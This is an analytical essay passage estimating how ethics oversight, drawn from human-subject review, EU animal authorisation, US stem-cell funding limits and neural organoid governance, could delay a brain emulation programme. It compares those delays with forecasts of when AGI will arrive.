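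Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, cites a study of a Parkinson's disease trial in which having each site's own board review the trial cost more than $100,000. About three-quarters of the changes to the consent form were standard institutional wording, and the boards made no substantive changes to the protocol. Most of that expense came from having many boards review the same trial, which a single emulation laboratory or a country with one national panel would avoid. Rice notes that when the National Cancer Institute set up a central board for large cancer trials, reviews became faster and took less staff time.

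Rice, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Florida, also argues that review boards drive scientists towards animal research. Animal committees approve nearly everything, and quickly, he says, and universities promote people for publishing papers, so scientists who would rather study people use animals instead. This redirection would be important if it were common. His evidence is mostly conversations with colleagues and his department's experience of hiring someone just to handle submissions to the review board. He acknowledges that he has "no hard evidence that quantifies this problem".

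Some other evidence points against him. In the 2012 survey of federally funded researchers, animal work ranked as a heavier burden than research on volunteers. But mostly different people rated the two, so the survey doesn't show which system the same scientist would find harder. Funding may also explain the preference for animals, since Rice reports that at least half of NIH's external funding went to animal research. One of his own examples suggests that habit is another reason. When he was developing a blood-clotting product, colleagues advised him to test it in rabbits and then dogs, although he thought laboratory tests on human blood would be easier.

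If Rice is right, strict review of emulated humans would encourage laboratories to keep working on emulated animals for longer. Some researchers might switch to AI that doesn't copy a brain, which the rules wouldn't cover. That would worry people who want emulation to arrive before de novo AGI.

Human review relies on consent, and in that important respect it suits emulation poorly. A volunteer can refuse to take part or withdraw later. An emulated person can't consent to the experiment that creates it, and it isn't obvious that the person whose brain was scanned can consent on its behalf. If the emulation wants to withdraw, somebody has to keep it running or decide to switch it off. Standards written for people would also forbid much of the trial and error involved in building an emulation, such as running a version with faulty connections to see what goes wrong. Losing these experiments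 could set a programme back far more than a two- or three-month wait for approval, and approval times don't measure that loss.

### The American limits on stem-cell research

In 1998 James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Extracting the cells destroyed the embryos, and many Americans objected. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for embryonic stem cell research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money, but laboratories that also held federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate. The policy lasted until March 2009.

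Researchers have measured this policy's effect against a comparison group, which nobody appears to have done for animal rules. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells that NIH had listed just before the policy. For each year up to 2007, they counted how many papers by American scientists and how many by scientists elsewhere cited these 16. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both fields took off in 1998 with American discoveries, but the policy didn't affect RNA interference, and laboratories couldn't easily switch between the two.

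Their statistical model adjusts for the year and for the age of each paper, but the basic calculation is

relative American output = (US ÷ foreign papers on stem cells) ÷ (US ÷ foreign papers on RNA interference)

with each ratio measured against its level before the policy. For example, suppose that American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year in both fields before 2001. Later, Americans publish 120 stem-cell papers to the foreigners' 200, and 180 papers on RNA interference to the foreigners' 200. The result is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, so American stem-cell output is a third lower than expected, even though it has grown by 20%.

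Furman and colleagues found that American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The best-funded scientists recovered first. At the top 25 American universities, the shortfall averaged about 33% and had nearly disappeared after 2003. Other American institutions had an average shortfall of 46% and never fully caught up. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State grants for stem-cell research can't have started the recovery, because the first ones came in December 2005.

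The large shortfall in 2001 is hard to attribute to the policy. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so many of the papers published in 2001 began before Bush's announcement in August, and some began before his election. They suggest that uncertainty about future funding deterred scientists. If so, a long public argument about whether to regulate emulation could slow the work before any rule existed. But the shortfall might also have had unrelated causes, such as growing investment in other countries.

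Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that the policy had no significant overall effect after a brief lag. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that American scientists had contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference and a higher share than in other stem-cell research.

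The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Only 42 of the papers that Vakili and colleagues counted appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. Their total therefore comes mostly from the years when Americans were catching up, and a bad start would barely change it. Furman and colleagues also counted every paper that cited the core 16, which must include many that didn't use the cells. So the policy probably caused a serious but temporary setback in a field that was still small.

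Where governments went further and restricted the research by law, the effect seems to have lasted. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, as having constrained embryonic stem-cell research. Scientists in those countries contributed to 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells over the same period. Scientists in countries with permissive rules contributed to 54% of the embryonic stem-cell papers and 43% of the others. American scientists also worked with colleagues in permissive countries much more often on embryonic stem cells than in other fields.

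A fall in one country's output can overstate the delay to the whole field. If American scientists would otherwise have produced a third of the world's work and lost 40% of it, the world lost about 13%, assuming scientists elsewhere made up none of the difference. They probably made up some of it, since researchers in China, India and Brazil told one interviewer that American reluctance gave them an opening.

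The stem-cell record suggests that a government's refusal to fund certain emulation work could set back its country's universities badly for two or three years, before they recovered by finding donors and foreign partners. But the recovery might be much slower for emulation because it costs so much more. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, an amount private donors could match, whereas emulating a mouse might cost over a billion dollars. The restriction would not affect companies with enough investment, so the work would shift from universities to them.

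But the stem-cell policy is a poor model for welfare review. No committee examined each project, and a scientist couldn't get approval for a new cell line by handling it more carefully. By contrast, animal committees approve most projects after asking for changes. The stem-cell figures are therefore a better guide to the effects of refusing to fund emulations of mammals than to the effects of requiring permission for them.

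### Brain tissue grown in the laboratory

Neural organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue that scientists grow from human stem cells to study how the brain develops and what goes wrong in disease. The largest contain one or two million neurons, about as many as there are in a bee's brain, and some have survived in the laboratory for nearly two years. Scientists also connect several organoids to form an assembloid, or transplant organoids into the brains of animals.

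Today's brain organoids probably feel nothing. In a dish they have no senses or body, and they lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many scientists think mammals need for consciousness. But scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so people are designing oversight before anyone knows whether organoids can suffer. Brain emulation would raise the same difficulty.

Opinion about whether organoids need new oversight has changed quickly. Heidt's *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models* reports that in April 2021 the US National Academies suggested existing regulation was sufficient. In November 2025 a group of scientists, ethicists, lawyers, journalists and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California and concluded that existing regulation wasn't enough. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and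 Assembloid Research* gives their reasons: university committees look at one project at a time, nobody knows how much organoid research is going on, and the main professional guidelines have had only three substantial revisions in 18 years. Under those guidelines, scientists should report work on organoids in a dish, but nobody is required to review it.

The Asilomar report recommends that funders support a two- to three-year process to produce draft guidelines, a system for monitoring the field and a plan for a permanent organisation. Participants also suggested comparing organoids with simple animals and deciding in advance what combination of size, complexity and function should trigger a compulsory ethical review.

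Participants at the meeting worried a lot about the burden on researchers. One working group wanted oversight to be "simple, light touch, not bureaucratic". Others listed too much bureaucracy and unnecessary delay to ethical science among the ways a system could fail. Most groups preferred guidance to binding rules, with journals and funders encouraging scientists to follow it, and the report advises against banning research on the basis of speculation. Patient advocates didn't want the research to slow down. But nobody put a figure on how much burden would be acceptable. Many participants also work on organoids or fund the research, so they had reasons to prefer a light system.

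Britain may go further. In May 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* made nine recommendations. The first is that the government should explore future statutory regulation of emerging biotechnologies, with guidance on best practice filling the gap in the short term. But according to the report's foreword, uncertainty about where the science is going makes it hard to envisage effective and proportionate regulation. Emily Jackson, a law professor and the working group's chair, described the aim as supporting valuable research while strengthening its ethics, in Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*.

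Existing regulators have only a partial role. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, welcomed the recommendations but noted that organoid research falls within its remit only if it involves people or their tissue (HRA, 2026). By July the council had brought together scientists and others to start work on the guidance, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

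If emulation follows the same path as organoid research, its first oversight will be voluntary guidance that costs laboratories little, and compulsory review will come later, when models pass some threshold. Organoid research shows how such oversight might begin, but not yet what it costs, because nobody has worked under the new arrangements long enough to measure that.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. First, organoid research uses cells from human donors and sometimes transplants them into live animals, so existing committees already see some of it. Once researchers have collected the data for an emulation, there may be no donor or animal left for those committees to protect. Second, the reasons for thinking that organoids feel nothing don't carry over well, because an emulation copies the wiring of a working brain and researchers need to give it a simulated body and senses. The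 fly brain that Eon Systems connected to a virtual body receives signals from its surroundings, unlike an organoid in a dish, but a threshold based on the number of neurons would flag a large organoid first because it has about ten times as many.

### Carrying on or stopping altogether

McKeown (2023) argues in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* that scientists should continue organoid research even if organoids might suffer. He begins with a dilemma. Scientists might have to create organoids that suffer to find out which ones can, but if they don't find out, they may cause suffering without knowing it. One solution would be to create consciousness deliberately, learn what produces it, and keep all later organoids below that level. McKeown rejects this because he expects the most useful models of brain disease to be complex enough to suffer. Stress research,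 for example, may need a model that can experience stress.

He would therefore let the research go on without a rule that stops it when consciousness appears. He compares this with animal research, where society accepts some suffering for the sake of medicine, and he admits that critics could fairly call his view speciesist. A government that took the same view of emulations would impose almost no delay and offer them little protection. But his argument depends on the prospect of treatments for human disease, so it would support emulating a brain to study epilepsy much better than emulating one to beat de novo AGI.

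In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He mainly fears that conscious software could suffer and that people could copy it in enormous numbers. He wants researchers to refine the moratorium gradually as the evidence improves.

An emulated mouse would very probably fall under the ban, and an emulated fly might, depending on what counts as knowingly taking a risk. If the ban began in January 2027, a team ready to run its emulation would have to wait 23 years, longer than the whole twenty-year programme in the earlier examples. The actual delay could be shorter, because scientists could go on recording and mapping animal brains in the meantime. But they would lose much of the benefit of that work, because modellers need to run their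 models to discover which measurements are missing.

Countries might not obey a moratorium. The Asilomar participants noted broad agreement that editing the genes of human embryos to produce children is still too risky, and that little direct research on it is going on. This suggests that scientists in many countries can hold back at the same time. Chimpanzee research also largely ended in the United States, but most scientists there could do without it. Emulation could bring large commercial and scientific rewards, which makes it more like embryonic stem cell research, where permissive countries pulled ahead of restrictive ones. If one large country stayed outside the moratorium, the field would probably lose much less than 23 years, and emulations made there would have only the protection that country chose to give them.

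## A worked estimate for an emulation programme

Estimating how long oversight would delay emulation requires a budget and a schedule for the work, and published figures for both vary widely.

### What emulation might cost

The cheapest emulation that would teach scientists much is of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Maximilian Schons, gives an itemised budget of about $100 million. Schons led the project behind both documents.

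His budget allows $75 million for recording the brains of 50 animals over three years and then mapping their wiring. Another $10 million is for a virtual body and experiments on the brain's slower chemical signals, and $1 million is for a chemically labelled connectome. The remaining $15 million is a reserve. He declines to guess the cost of further experiments on those chemical signals and on how connections grow and disappear. An emulation whose connections can't change couldn't learn much, so $100 million looks more like a minimum than a best estimate.

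Estimates of what it would cost just to map the wiring of a mouse brain differ by a factor of several hundred. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that taking the images would cost $200 million to $300 million and that correcting the computer's tracing errors by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The work could take 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a cheaper method, calculates from Wellcome's figures that hand correction accounts for more than 95% of the total.

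Most of the disagreement is about how much of that correction can be automated. Google researchers have since released a tracing program called PATHFINDER, which by Schons's calculation makes the correction about 84 times faster. If the cost fell in proportion, it would drop from $7 billion to $21 billion to between $83 million and $250 million. His guide estimates that a first mouse map would cost $200 million to $300 million and each later one $50 million to $75 million.

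IFP, a think tank in Washington, published a more optimistic plan to map five small mammals in five years for $150 million, or $30 million each. The head of E11 Bio and a co-founder of the organisation that set it up wrote the plan, so they have an interest in making the work look affordable.

A map is only one part of an emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and a human one tens of billions. He warns that either figure could be ten times too low.

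### When it might arrive

Schons's optimistic dates, which assume generous funding and no major setbacks, are the mid-2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human. His more conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The Allen Institute says only that it is probably a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date for the technology as 2064.

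Even the late 2040s may be early for an emulation of a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't copy any one person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, says most estimates assume a model whose connections never change. According to the essay, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories.

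Some projects promise results sooner. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model can learn to predict a brain's activity without copying its wiring, so the Stanford project could succeed without producing an emulation.

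### The illustrative programme

Suppose a team has $100 million and ten years to emulate a larval zebrafish. The budget comes from Schons. The schedule is two years longer than the top of his three-to-eight-year range, which leaves some room for the experiments he couldn't price. The example uses a fish because regulators who borrowed the animal rules would leave an emulated fly unprotected.

Suppose also that the rules apply to the software from the first day. The estimate excludes the cost of the existing rules on the team's live fish. The three regimes below are committee review on the American model, state authorisation on the European model, and a temporary ban.

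### Committee review

If the programme has five lines of work, each with its own protocol, and each protocol needs a fresh approval every three years, it would need 20 approvals in ten years. At $3,500 each, the University of Arizona's fee for full committee review, they would cost $70,000, or 0.07% of the budget. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be only 0.7%.

Ten times is not enough, however, because the fee leaves out the researchers' own time. The survey evidence suggested that compliance takes about 5% of a laboratory's resources, which here would be $5 million, more than 70 times the fees. That is probably too high for this programme, which would spend much of its money on microscopes and mapping. If half the budget paid for staff and the 5% applied only to that half, the cost would be $2.5 million.

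If output rises with the square root of the budget, as assumed earlier, the cost of compliance lengthens the programme by six weeks to three months.

A first approval that took 49 days, the recent average at Washington University in St. Louis, would also delay the programme by more than a month and a half if the team had nothing else to do, but not at all if it applied while raising money. Waiting for amendments to be approved would add another one to three months if it lengthened the schedule by 1 to 2.5%, the range estimated earlier for teams that can keep three-quarters of their work going while they wait.

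Altogether, committee review would delay the programme by roughly three to eight months, or 2 to 6%. The upper figure counts some time twice, since scientists can fill in forms while they wait.

### State authorisation

Now assume that the programme has five stages, that each needs its own authorisation, and that the team can't apply for one until it has finished the previous stage. If every decision takes the EU's full 40 working days, the team waits 40 weeks in total. That is about nine months, or 8% of the schedule, if no other work can go on during the waits.

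The European record suggests that most decisions need less than 40 working days, but some need more. If the regulator returned all five applications once and took another 40 working days over each, as can happen in Britain, the waits would total 80 weeks, about 18 months or 15% of the schedule.

A new authority for emulations would have inexperienced staff and no agreed severity scale, so it would probably start out more like France, which usually missed the deadline in 2018, than like Finland, which was punctual.

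### A three-year ban

Suppose the government bans one class of run for three years, such as runs of a complete vertebrate brain model. If the whole programme has to stop, it finishes three years late, a delay of 30%.

The actual delay would depend heavily on when the ban began. In Schons's plan the recordings alone take three years, and a team could make most of them without running a complete model. A ban during those years would mainly deprive the team of feedback about what to measure next. If the ban began once the data were complete and the team was fitting its model, it would have little other work to do.

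The American limits on stem-cell funding suggest a figure in between. Output averaged about 56% below the expected level over the first three years. With the same shortfall, the emulation programme would lose 20 months of work, or 17%. American output then stayed 29% below the expected level for another four years. If emulation recovered as slowly, the total loss would be about 34 months.

The comparison is rough because a ban would also stop privately funded work, and because the policy may not have caused all of the early shortfall.

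### Which assumption matters most

The table applies the earlier formula for waiting to waits of 40 working days and gives the delay in months.

| Approvals in sequence | A quarter of each wait delays the work | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 18 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 18 | 37 |

Doubling any one of the formula's three inputs doubles the delay, so the inputs that matter most are those that could plausibly vary most. Typical waits vary fourfold, from about four weeks at the faster American universities to 16 weeks for a British application returned once. The share of each wait that holds up the work might also vary fourfold, from a quarter to the whole.

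The number of approvals could vary much more. A European authorisation can last five years, so two broad ones could cover the whole programme, and the team could apply for the second while still working under the first. But Schons describes emulation as a pipeline with "dozens of sequential dependencies". If 24 of those steps each needed a separate approval, and all other work stopped during each wait, the programme would finish 44 months late, a longer delay than the three-year ban would cause.

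So a government that wanted both protection and speed should focus first on how much each approval covers. Hiring more reviewers would help less, because even halving every wait would save only as much time as merging each pair of approvals into one. But broader approvals would require reviewers to judge experiments that the team hadn't yet planned in detail.

### Could oversight change which comes first?

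These delays matter most to people who hope that human emulation will arrive before de novo AGI. A ten-year fish programme is only an early step towards human emulation, so the estimate has to cover the whole schedule. If human emulation would otherwise arrive in 2048, about 22 years from now, an 8% delay postpones it by 21 months and a 30% delay by more than six and a half years.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects fast progress towards AGI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model has to succeed in only half its attempts. In March 2026, METR, which tests AI models, estimated one model's task length at 16 hours or more.

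Seven more doublings would take that to about 2,000 hours, a working year, in the second half of 2028. This is a simple extrapolation, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A system that finished year-long software projects half the time might also fall short of AGI. But even if AGI took until 2036, the end of the LessWrong essay's most likely range, it would arrive about 12 years before the optimistic date for human emulation, and removing all oversight wouldn't close that gap.

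The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, represents the slow view. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. A system counts as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

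With these dates, oversight could affect whether emulation or AI comes first. Emulation in 2048 would come just before the experts' median date for AI, an 8% delay would make it roughly a tie, and a 30% delay would put emulation clearly second. But this requires both slow progress in AI and the most optimistic schedule for emulation. On Schons's conservative dates, emulation comes second by nearly two decades or more under any oversight regime. His 20 to 50 years of uncertainty is also far larger than the delay from ordinary review, so nobody could tell in advance whether review would change the order.

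### Emulation after AGI

Oversight might matter more if AGI came first and then helped to build emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that human emulation would still take at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year, because biological processes limit how fast the research can go. The work has three stages, each of which depends on the one before. Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change over time, partly because each batch of cultured neurons takes one to three months to mature. They would then need two to four months to test the method on a mouse, and another two to four months to scan the human brain.

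If each of those three stages needed its own authorisation, taking 40 working days, the waits would total about five and a half months. That is a small part of a 22-year schedule but nearly half of a 12-month one.

According to the essay, emulations could matter for safety in this period only if countries agreed to a moratorium on further AI development. The essay models the moratorium as having a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, so the chance that it survives for *t* months is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>. If *h* is one in twelve, a moratorium has about a 37% chance of lasting the 12 months that emulation needs. The extra five and a half months for oversight would lower that chance to 23%, a drop of 14 percentage points. The model wasn't built to measure the effect of oversight, but using it this way only requires changing the date when emulation arrives.

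That is a large loss, but in a scenario the author considers very unlikely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and a 10% chance that countries could then agree on a moratorium, or 1% for both. Multiplying the 14 points by 1% gives an expected loss of about 0.14 points. These probabilities are guesses, and the essay notes that Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote the appendices behind some of its other estimates.

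By this account, oversight of today's research would matter even less. The author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would make it arrive only 0.2 to 0.3 months sooner after AGI, since a capable AI would redo most of the work. If oversight wasted 8% of that money, emulation would arrive less than a day later.

Delay could also be good if partial progress towards emulation would speed up AI, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues. The LessWrong essay estimates that $100 million of spending would speed up AI by only about a day, so on its figures the harm from funding emulation and the harm from delaying it are both tiny.

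Neuroscience may be able to make AI safer without a working emulation. IFP proposes using wiring maps to find out how mammals' reward circuits make them cooperative, so that AI developers can learn from the design. If Congress funded the plan in 2027, its five-year schedule would end in 2032, before many forecasters expect AGI. The plan doesn't require running an emulation, so rules on emulations wouldn't delay it.
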